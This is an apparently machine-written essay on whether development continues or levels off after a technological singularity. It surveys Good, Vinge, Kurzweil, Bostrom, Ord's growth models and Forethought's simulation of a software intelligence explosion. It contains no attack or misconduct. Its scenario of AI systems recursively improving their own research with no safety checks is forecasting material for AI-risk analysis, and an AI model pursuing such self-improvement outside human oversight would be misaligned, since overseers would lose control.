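# After the technological singularity: does development continue, and does it level off?

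## What "after the singularity" means and the shapes growth can take

The technological singularity is a supposed future period in which machine intelligence improves itself and makes progress so fast that earlier forecasts stop working. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with the computing pioneer John von Neumann about ever faster technical change that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives this as one of the earliest examples of the concept.

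After a singularity, if one happens, progress might stall soon, rise a very long way towards the limits set by physics, or never stop. The writers who made the idea famous mostly wrote about the lead-up, and they settled much less about what comes afterwards than readers tend to assume.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in AI capability because AI systems build better AI systems. His argument is about how the process starts. He declined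 to speculate on where it leads, asking "who am I to guess" what principles the later machines would devise.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, did consider a ceiling. He imagined machines that could retrieve information, translate, and even write music and poetry, but whose work would all be uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. He would still be right if machines passed that level, improved a thousandfold and then stopped, because he was only ruling out a ceiling somewhere around human talent. By "explosive" he meant only far faster than anything before in any science, so explosive growth could still end.

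In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) shifted the emphasis from the machine to the limits of forecasting. He described a point at which "our models must be discarded". He could discuss the days and months after it only by analogy, chiefly with the rise of humankind among the animals. In his essay, progress levels off in the scenario where no singularity occurs. If brains turned out to be vastly more powerful than engineers supposed, people would fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance curves would flatten in the early 2000s, and the world would settle into a golden age that was also an end of progress. He expected minds to keep growing after a singularity, because a mind of fixed capacity would after a few thousand years resemble a repeating tape loop.

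The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that predictability need not fall with distance in time. Nobody may know where a traveller will be after one hour, yet everybody may know that she will have arrived after five. Ruling out even one scenario is also a degree of prediction. Vinge's limit of foresight therefore need not be taken so strictly that any study of the aftermath becomes pointless. He may be right that no one can foresee what later minds will want or invent, but physics still limits what they can do.

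In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, available online as the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributed it to the exponential growth of technology as a whole, and Bostrom notes that this makes his version more gradual than Vinge's. In his account, growth rates stay finite, and the change looks like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced their own minds. Of the three men, only Kurzweil sketched a last stage, in which intelligence spreads from Earth until it has "saturated" the matter and energy of the universe. This would be a kind of ceiling, though an extremely distant one, and the chapter presents it as a vision rather than a calculation.

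### Nine senses of one word

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in circulation. Three large groups match the three authors: accelerating change (Kurzweil), a horizon beyond which prediction fails (Vinge), and an intelligence explosion (Good), which he groups with the emergence of superintelligence, a sense he also lists separately. The remaining senses are these:

- technology that speeds up the making of better technology, whether or not it is intelligent;
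- a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells gave rise to bodies;
- a crisis that arises because growing interconnection brings both larger gains and more instability;
- the point on an S-shaped curve at which acceleration turns into deceleration;
- progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which few if any people think plausible.

Some definitions of "singularity" settle in advance whether development levels off. Defining it as the turning point of an S-shaped curve assumes a levelling-off, while defining it as infinite progress rules one out. The other senses leave the question open. The infinite-progress sense also causes a persistent confusion with *mathematical* singularities, which are points at which a quantity in a formula becomes infinite. Some critics dismiss the technological singularity as unphysical for this reason, but progress can be very fast and still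 finite.

### Which quantity levels off?

A plateau is a lasting level that a quantity approaches and does not exceed. A ceiling is the highest value that the quantity can take, in a model or under physical law. Both terms are vague unless the quantity is specified. Candidates include the ability of a single system, the efficiency of technology, total computing power, economic output, and knowledge.

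To illustrate a limit on ability, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagines a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe (Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*). A perfect strategy is easy to learn, and once a computer has learned it, more speed lets it move sooner but not play better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line to the end of the game. That search is not feasible in practice, so players could keep improving without ever reaching perfect play.

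For the real world, Hutter uses a formal measure of intelligence, defined as an agent's expected performance across all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The score lies between zero and one, so ability has a ceiling by construction, and the top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. But the ceiling depends on the choice of scale. If a program's score *I* rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, then 1/(1 − *I*) rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and it goes to infinity as *I* approaches one. Hutter finds the original scale more natural but allows that a tiny lead near the top might decide every contest that matters. He doubts that humans are already close to the maximum but says he cannot rule it out.

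Total computing can also grow without gains in efficiency. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes better and better computers, from an outward one, in which more matter becomes computers of the same quality. Inward growth ends when computers are as good as physics allows per unit of matter, and outward growth ends when the accessible matter runs out. A civilisation could reach the first limit early and keep adding computers for a very long time.

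Better software can get the same result with less computation, so researchers use the term *effective compute* for computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If hardware improves tenfold and new programs need only a tenth of the computation for the same result, effective compute rises a hundredfold, or by two *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten). If chips stopped improving, effective compute could keep rising until the software couldn't be made any more efficient.

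Sandberg considers the possibility that the universe is finitely complex, with a finite number of useful facts, each harder to find than the last. Knowledge would then level off, but other forms of value could keep growing, and an economy with nothing left to discover could still build. Conversely, Hutter expects that a society of software minds on a fixed stock of computers would keep producing inventions, fashions and art, although he thinks an intelligence explosion there is implausible.

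### Five shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount each period. Exponential growth multiplies the total by the same factor each period, so its percentage rate is constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises over time.

Singular growth is an extreme form of super-exponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if the model held. Hutter quotes an illustration by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose AI researchers of human ability need two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, they then think twice as fast and complete the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4).

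A logistic curve starts out nearly exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. Its growth rate is proportional to *X*(*K* − *X*), where *X* is the present level and *K* is the ceiling. While *X* is small, *K* − *X* hardly changes, so growth is close to exponential. As *X* nears the ceiling, *K* − *X* approaches zero and growth slows towards zero with it.

Suppose five quantities all start at 1. Each period, the linear one gains 1 and the exponential one doubles. The super-exponential one grows by 100% in the first period, 110% in the second, 120% in the third, and so on. The singular one follows the formula 12/(12 − *t*), where *t* is the number of periods. The logistic one almost doubles each period at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000.

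| Period | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Singular | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 21 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 128 | 2 | 60 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 895 | 3 | 204 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 7,268 | 6 | 506 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 67,597 | no finite value | 804 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | about 1.7 billion | no finite value | 999 |

After four periods the logistic and exponential figures differ by less than 2%, and after six by about 6%. Few real measurements of technology are good enough to tell them apart at that stage. A good exponential fit also doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million would produce the same early figures and delay the bend by about ten periods. The singular column trails even the linear one until period 11 and then overtakes all the others before period 12, so slow growth today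 is weak evidence against singular growth.

A visible slowdown is not conclusive either, because a series of small S-curves can add up to a long exponential. In Kurzweil's account, as Sandberg summarises it, each method of building computers grows exponentially until its potential is exhausted, and then a new method takes over.

One equation in Sandberg's survey can produce several of these shapes. Let knowledge *X* grow at a rate proportional to *X* raised to a power φ. If φ lies between 0 and 1, growth continues forever but its percentage rate falls. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly greater than 1, *X* reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg compares this infinity with those in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. On that reading, such a curve may describe the approach to the singularity quite well, but it cannot describe the aftermath,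 because something outside the model must start to determine growth before the date at which *X* would become infinite.

Growth may eventually have to continue at a falling percentage rate, because nothing travels faster than light. The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and Sandberg concludes that growth which depends on material resources must eventually slow to a rate like this. Cubic growth has no ceiling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A civilisation that had expanded at full speed for a thousand years would take about 260 more years to double its volume, and one that had expanded for a million years would take about 260,000.

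### Where a plateau would lie

Bostrom sorts the possible futures of humanity into four families. In *extinction*, the species dies out without a successor. In *recurrent collapse*, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds within a narrow band of development. In *plateau*, technology levels off while life remains recognisably human. In *posthumanity*, technological or economic development radically changes the human condition. Bostrom says minds that run as software would qualify as posthuman because of their numbers, their control over what they perceive, and their life expectancy.

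Bostrom uses "plateau" to mean a permanent level "not radically far above" the present one. In his scheme, a singularity is a steep route into posthumanity rather than a slow one, and any levelling-off after it would happen far above that plateau, well inside the posthuman region. It is therefore a mistake to cite his doubts about a plateau as doubts about levelling-off in general.

He considers three things that could hold technology near the human level permanently and finds none of them convincing. Physical law appears to permit posthuman forms of organisation. Technical difficulty, if it consists of many steps that are each feasible, would only delay progress. A collective decision to stop would have to be worldwide and permanent, and it could not rely on means, such as total surveillance or the technological control of minds, that would themselves transform the human condition. The argument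 from physics does not apply to a high plateau. Physical laws that allow progress beyond the human level may well prevent it further up, and a civilisation that had attained nearly everything they allow, a state known as technological maturity, would have levelled off while remaining posthuman.

That leaves three answers to test, and each can be true of one quantity and false of another.

In the first shape, growth levels off early, perhaps within a few orders of magnitude of the point where machines take over research. Bostrom suggests this might happen because researchers make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Unless intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, the feedback weakens.

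The second answer is that growth continues through many orders of magnitude until physical law or the supply of matter stops it. How long this takes depends on the growth rate. Thirty orders of magnitude are about a hundred doublings, which take a century at one doubling a year and just over eight years at one a month.

The third answer is that at least one quantity grows forever without a ceiling. This growth need not be explosive. A quantity that grows with the cube of time would be enough, even though its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

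## What mathematical models of self-improvement imply about a ceiling

Before Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modeled a similar series of ever shorter doublings in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reduces Solomonoff's idea to the same sum as Yudkowsky's, in which infinitely many doublings of computing speed take 4 years in total.

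Solomonoff's own version also includes a budget, which buys machine labour each year and so adds to the community of human and artificial computer scientists. The price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of that community, and a community of the original size halves the price every four years. As the price falls, the budget buys more artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper still. With any positive budget, the community eventually becomes infinite. This takes about four and a half years if one year's budget could buy machines equal to the entire human community at starting prices, about 11 years with a tenth of that budget, and about 21 and a half with a hundredth.

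Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and he thought the weak assumption was that the price of computing would keep falling steadily. That fall had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He could see enough candidate technologies to cut the price by several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that he had only faith based on past performance. He forecast instead that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

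In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) tested how growth changes when the feedback between knowledge and computer speed is weakened. He first assumed that speed rises exponentially with knowledge and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to speed. Speed then becomes infinite at a finite date. This still happens if speed rises only as the exponential of the square root, or even the fourth root, of knowledge. If speed is merely proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and speed stays finite. But if the number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge and again becomes infinite at a finite date.

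*Re: Hans Moravec*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1999), quotes a message to an internet mailing list in which Hal Finney objected to this line of reasoning. Finney thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of their effort.

### Diminishing returns do not make a plateau

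Economists usually represent diminishing returns with a power law. Let *A* be some measure of an AI system's ability or efficiency, and let its growth per unit of time be

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

where *k* is a constant. This is the equation from Sandberg's survey with *r* in place of φ, so growth is slower than exponential if *r* is below 1, exponential if it is exactly 1, and singular if it is above 1. An *r* of 0 gives linear growth, and an *r* of ½ gives growth with the square of time. (Studies of AI research often use the same letter for a different quantity, the returns to research.)

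Even as new ideas get harder to find, *r* can exceed 1. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers, and *r* exceeds 1 if their extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty. Ord describes recent economic models that work this way.

No value of *r* produces a plateau. If *r* is −1, every gain makes the next one harder, yet *A* still grows with the square root of time and eventually passes any level. Ord attributes this to the simplicity of the formula, which makes returns diminish in the same way at every scale, so they can slow growth but not stop it. An estimate of *r* below 1 is therefore evidence against an explosion, but not evidence that development levels off.

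If a ceiling exists, the borderline at *r* = 1 matters less than it seems. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) calculated when *A* becomes infinite if *k* and the starting level both equal 1. This happens at time 1 for an exponent of 2, time 10 for 1.1, and time 100 for 1.01. Suppose something stops growth at a trillion times the starting level. *A* reaches that level at time 31.8 with an exponent of 0.99, 27.6 with an exponent of 1, and 24.1 with an exponent of 1.01. The three curves are much alike below the ceiling, although only the last is singular.

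### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord's first step is to drop the power law and let the speed of improvement be any function of the present level, *f*(*A*). At level *A*, a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from the starting level to infinity.

If the total is finite, *A* reaches infinity at that date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He adds that *f*(*A*) must stay positive as *A* rises, or *A* stops growing.

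Suppose *A* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *A*². Going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, from 4 to 8 an eighth, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take one unit of time in total. If *A* instead grows at a rate of *A*, every doubling takes equally long and the total time is infinite.

The function *A* log *A* falls between these two. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times do not shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Starting from 10, *A* is about 10^2.7 after one unit of time, 10^7.4 after two, 10^20 after three and 10^55 after four. The number of digits grows exponentially, so *A* itself grows faster than exponentially, but it is finite at every date. Moravec had found the same behaviour with an almost identical formula in 2003, and noticed that squaring the logarithmic factor makes *A* infinite in finite time again.

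Ord gives an example of how such a function might arise. He supposes that each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow in these equations, and that a small change in returns would push growth out of it.

Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred *A* log *A* growth to singular growth because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But *A* log *A* growth only postpones that difficulty, since it has no ceiling either and a finite world would stop it too.

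### Generation time

The models so far treat improvement as continuous, but in practice developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. Ord therefore models improvement in rounds, where the level after each round is the previous level plus *f*(*A*).

If *f*(*A*) is *A*² and *A* starts at 2, *A* becomes infinite at time ½ in the continuous version. If each round instead takes one unit of time, *A* goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It soon becomes enormous but is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds fit into the time before then and each adds a finite amount.

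Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*, by analogy with the average age of parents when their children are born. To allow for rounds that get shorter, he proves a theorem with two conditions. *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if:

- the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total (he calls this the Zeno condition); and
- *A* passes every finite level if the rounds continue without end (the boundlessness condition).

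If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds are complete by any date, so *A* is still finite. If *A* has a finite bound, more rounds cannot take it past that bound. If the generation times have a finite total and *A* has no finite bound, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and *A* passes every finite level by then.

A process that fails one condition has no singularity, however easily it meets the other. Suppose the *n*th round takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. *A* grows extremely fast with each round, but the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, is infinite, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This process reaches infinity at about time 100, even though a gain of just 100 takes some 10^43 rounds.

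The theorem is about generation time, not doubling time. If each round takes a year but the gains per round keep growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays at one year. Growth is then faster than exponential but can never become infinite in finite time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar quantity, the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. The paper combines this delay with the gain that remains after the whole development process and with "frontier hardness", the decline in the productivity of further work as AI becomes more capable.

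Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months. An AI agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the agent good at research, so Ord expects such gains to run out soon if nothing else improves.

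His argument that generation time has a floor is a judgement about engineering, and he doesn't estimate how low the floor is. The argument makes singular growth improbable but leaves very fast growth possible.

### A worked example with a floor and a ceiling

Suppose each round doubles *A*, so generation time equals doubling time. The first doubling takes 24 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, with a minimum of one month. Growth stops after 40 doublings, which multiply *A* by about a trillion.

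The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. The sixth would take 0.75 months without the floor, so each of the remaining 35 doublings takes one month, and *A* reaches the ceiling after 81.5 months.

Without a floor or a ceiling, *A* would become infinite at month 48, the date of the supposed singularity. With the floor, *A* has doubled six times by then, to 64 times its starting level, and most of its growth comes later.

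Changing the two assumptions changes the date on which *A* reaches the ceiling. The table gives that date in months.

| Shortest possible doubling time | Ceiling at 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Ceiling at 40 doublings (about 10^12) | Ceiling at 100 doublings (about 10^30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 84 | 264 | 624 |
| 1 month | 51.5 | 81.5 | 141.5 |
| 0.1 months | 48.0 | 51.0 | 57.0 |
| no minimum | just under 48 | just under 48 | just under 48 |

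If the doubling time cannot fall below a tenth of a month, raising the ceiling by 27 orders of magnitude postpones the end of growth by only nine months. If it cannot fall below six months, the same increase postpones the end by 45 years. How long development continues after a singularity therefore depends at least as much on the minimum doubling time as on the ceiling.

Ord describes a similar course in four phases. At first, human researchers alone drive exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards the minimum that machine speed allows, and growth becomes super-exponential. Once they reach that minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, *A* nears its ceiling and flattens. The first 46.5 months of the example correspond to the super-exponential phase, and the following 35 to the fast exponential one.

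This sequence depends on each round multiplying *A* by a fixed factor, which Ord finds plausible. If each round only added a fixed amount, the floor would make growth linear. Ord does not predict that the sequence will happen. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

### What could stop the climb

The example ends abruptly. A more realistic model subtracts a drag that is negligible at first and grows faster than the improvement does. For exponential growth, the standard choice is

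d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

which is the logistic curve with its ceiling at *K*. With a ceiling 40 doublings up, the drag takes away less than 1% of the growth after 33 doublings, and half of it after 39. Ord uses the same device for super-exponential growth: he subtracts a second function from *f*(*A*), and the ceiling lies at the level where the two become equal.

He suggests two reasons for such a drag. The system may be nearing perfection, with little left to improve, or its size and complexity may be making further improvement harder. In the second case, growth could stop far below the optimum. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also predicts that growth rates will fall long before a singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. This is reasonable given how other growth processes behave, but it doesn't indicate the level at which growth would flatten.

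Growth may also end in collapse instead of a plateau. Sandberg reviews a model of cities by Bettencourt and colleagues in which growth is super-exponential until resources run short, then reverses. Innovation can postpone the collapse by loosening the limit on resources, but innovations have to come at ever shorter intervals.

Ord lists six places where the intelligence or efficiency of an AI system might level off:

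- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that was stacked against it, and it could not predict every chaotic system.
- **Intelligence per unit of resources.** With ideal hardware and programs, a civilisation in one solar system still has one star, out of some 200 billion in the galaxy.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
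- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power compared with some other design.
- **Training data.** Records contain little about some skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
- **The starting system.** Flaws in the first AI may stall the process before it meets any of the other limits.

Some of these ceilings would last longer than others. The limit on intelligence itself is permanent. The limit per solar system recedes slowly as a civilisation spreads. A limit on silicon chips or neural networks holds only until someone invents a replacement, so it would cause a lasting plateau only if the systems stuck there could never find one. Ord warns that writers sometimes assume, without saying so, that an explosion would reach the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting AI as perfectly rational or all-knowing.

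*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, distinguishes "recursively self-improving" from "unboundedly self-improving" and reports two theoretical results that support the distinction. Zenil argues that a language model training on its own output cannot improve without bound unless it keeps receiving information from outside or builds symbolic models. If he is right, the ceiling on training data is firm for closed loops, but an AI that runs experiments is not in a closed loop because it receives new information from them. The second result is that a finite series of internal revisions cannot move a program into a higher class of computation, which would take something like access to an external oracle, though the program might still improve by many orders of magnitude within its own class.

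Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to derive limits from quantities that data centres already record. They use the same test as the power law, in which an exponent above 1 leads to infinity. They then bound the speed of improvement using power supply, cooling, memory and bandwidth, together with Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. A tight enough bound rules out reaching infinity at a finite date.

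These bounds are a real advance on equations with no physical content, but they limit only the speed of improvement, so they don't show whether development levels off. As Ord points out, a maximum slope turns a growth curve into a straight line, and a maximum percentage growth rate turns it into an exponential. Both continue forever. The bounds also apply to a given set of facilities, and a civilisation could build more.

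### When the measure is infinite and the ability is not

A measure of progress can go to infinity even when the underlying change is finite. A machine that gets 90% of its tasks right fails on average once in 10 tasks. At 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. If it became perfectly reliable on some date, the average number of tasks between failures would go to infinity on that date, while the percentage correct would just reach 100. Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when they describe the same situation in different coordinates.

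Ord applies the point to a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon estimated by the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A system with an infinite time horizon would perfectly complete tasks of the kind in METR's test, however long they were. It might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

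Many recent gains in AI come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Where no such check exists, performance might level off however much effective compute a system had. Ord therefore says that many models of an intelligence explosion describe an *efficiency explosion*. Efficiency could keep growing after ability levels off.

Even the shape of a curve can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Taking logarithms can turn super-exponential growth into slower growth, but it can't remove an infinity, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. It also can't create or remove a ceiling, though other conversions can, as with Hutter's two scales for intelligence.

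Jafari and colleagues' standard measure of capability compares a system's error on a set of benchmarks with the lowest possible error and takes the logarithm of the ratio. If no system can go below that error, the measure has a maximum. A system with three times the minimum error is about 1.1 units from the top and can never gain more than that. Infinite capability, their main definition of a singularity, therefore cannot occur on the scale they propose for detecting it.

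### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

Suppose a measure of AI ability, *A*, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under the power law, rising growth rates mean that *r* is above 1 and *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, *A* would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

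Ord concludes from this that measurements over a finite range cannot settle whether growth is singular unless one already knows the form of *f*(*A*), because the answer depends on how the function behaves as *A* grows without limit. Slow improvement in one range may be followed by faster improvement later, or the reverse. If a 1% rise in *A* raises the speed of improvement by more than 1%, he counts this as limited evidence for an explosion. Near the borderline, small differences completely change the long-run outcome, and measurements of AI ability are too rough to detect them.

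The same difficulty applies to ceilings. In the worked example, an observer who recorded everything up to month 46.5 would see the same five doublings whether the minimum doubling time was one month, a tenth of a month or zero, and whether the ceiling was a thousand or 10^30 times the starting level.

The main weakness of these models as evidence about what follows a singularity is that the modeller chooses whether growth has a ceiling. The simple power law has no limiting term, while the logistic curve levels off because the modeller includes a limit, *K*. The logistic equation works equally well whether *K* is a thousand or 10^30, so the value has to come from elsewhere, for instance from estimates of how much more efficient software could become or from the physics of computing.

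The first signs of a slowdown would also give little warning. Ord recommends watching how strongly the speed of improvement responds to ability (*A*), and how that response changes over time. On a logistic curve, a 1% rise in *A* initially raises the speed by 1%. When *A* reaches a hundredth of its ceiling, the figure is still 0.99%, a drop far too small to detect in noisy data. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 0.89%, and only a little over three doublings remain.

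## What simulations and measurements of AI research show

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, presents a simulation built by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. The simulation uses an estimated ceiling rather than a freely chosen one. It starts when an AI company hands all its research to AI systems and follows the company's software until it stops improving. Forethought stresses that the underlying estimates are rough, but they are specific enough for other people to check and dispute.

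### How the simulation works

In the scenario, 30 AI systems of equal ability replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. Computing power then stays fixed, and only software improves. "Software" means every source of progress except more computing power, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the programs built around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software again. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill identify three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion, and this software loop is the classic one.

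Fixed computing power is a conservative assumption, since a company in this position would probably keep buying chips. But it isolates the effect of software. If software alone can produce large advances, a shortage of chip factories won't prevent an intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the six papers for the second doubling, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 for the third. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times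 as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and infinitely many doublings would fit into the first eight months.

Progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before. Researchers express this as the *returns to research*, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the slowing example *r* is about 0.6, and in the accelerating one it is about 1.7. Growth is exponential if *r* is 1. Ord also uses *r* for an exponent, which is a different quantity, although the dividing line for both is 1.

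A larger workforce doesn't speed up research in proportion, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and share the same computers. The simulation therefore includes a second number, *p*, which is how many times the pace of research doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles. The length of each doubling follows from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

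With *r* above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* stayed constant, software would become infinite at a finite date. The simulation prevents this by lowering *r* by a constant amount at every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. Halfway to the ceiling, counted in doublings, *r* is half its starting value.

Forethought acknowledges that this rule could easily be wrong. Returns might drop much sooner if further gains need enormous experiments, or they might not drop until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

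The simulation has four inputs:

| Input | Range | Median | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software research | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Researchers' estimates and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | The record of image recognition, with adjustments |
| Distance to the software ceiling | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 | A comparison with human learning, plus judgement |
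| Effect of parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Judgement, with little evidence |

### How fast research would go at first

For an earlier paper, five AI researchers estimated how much the 900-fold increase in labour would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought converts this into a tenfold speed-up of software research by assuming that software accounts for half of recent progress. When the researchers estimated the effect of each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their average nearly tripled to 14 times, or 28 for software. Both averages come from only five respondents.

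AI researchers consulted for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, estimated that they would work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Combined with a few other assumptions, this implies that 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would speed up research 21-fold. A simple economic model gives a 15-fold speed-up, with the faster thinking making research 5.5 times faster and the additional researchers making it another 2.8 times faster.

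Forethought's median of 8 is lower than most of these figures because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements by the time full automation arrives. In the model, the initial speed-up affects only the timing. If it is twice as large, each later doubling of software takes half as long, but software still goes through the same steps and reaches the same ceiling.

### Have returns to research been high enough?

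To estimate *r*, researchers need to know how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown. They usually measure improvement by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much computing it takes to reach it. Eth and Davidson collected several such measurements:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
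| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Training systems to play the video game Dota | 25 days |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (plausible range 5 to 14) |

The translation and game figures come from rougher analyses of shorter periods. Progress across computing as a whole has been much more uneven. Over several decades, nearly half of all algorithm families hardly became more efficient on large problems, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average. Individual kinds of software therefore often level off early. But AI developers can switch to another method when one stops improving, so it is risky to judge the whole field by the record of one algorithm.

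The research group Epoch estimated *r* for image recognition using the number of researchers as a measure of effort. Its central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logical puzzle. The number of researchers is a crude measure, because their average ability may have changed as the field grew.

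Forethought starts from the figure of 1.4 and adjusts it in five steps:

- It doubles the figure to 2.8, because better training methods make AI systems more capable as well as cheaper.
- It raises the figure to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning.
- It lowers the figure to 3, because computing power for experiments would stop growing.
- It lowers the figure to 1.7, because new generations of hardware would no longer create easy opportunities for new algorithms.
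- It lowers the figure to 1.2, because returns would probably worsen in the years before full automation.

The result is close to the starting value only because large adjustments in opposite directions roughly cancel. Without the first doubling, the remaining adjustments would leave *r* well below 1, and progress would slow from the start. An estimate in an appendix has *r* between 1 and 2, but it includes only efficiency gains and omits the reductions for fixed hardware.

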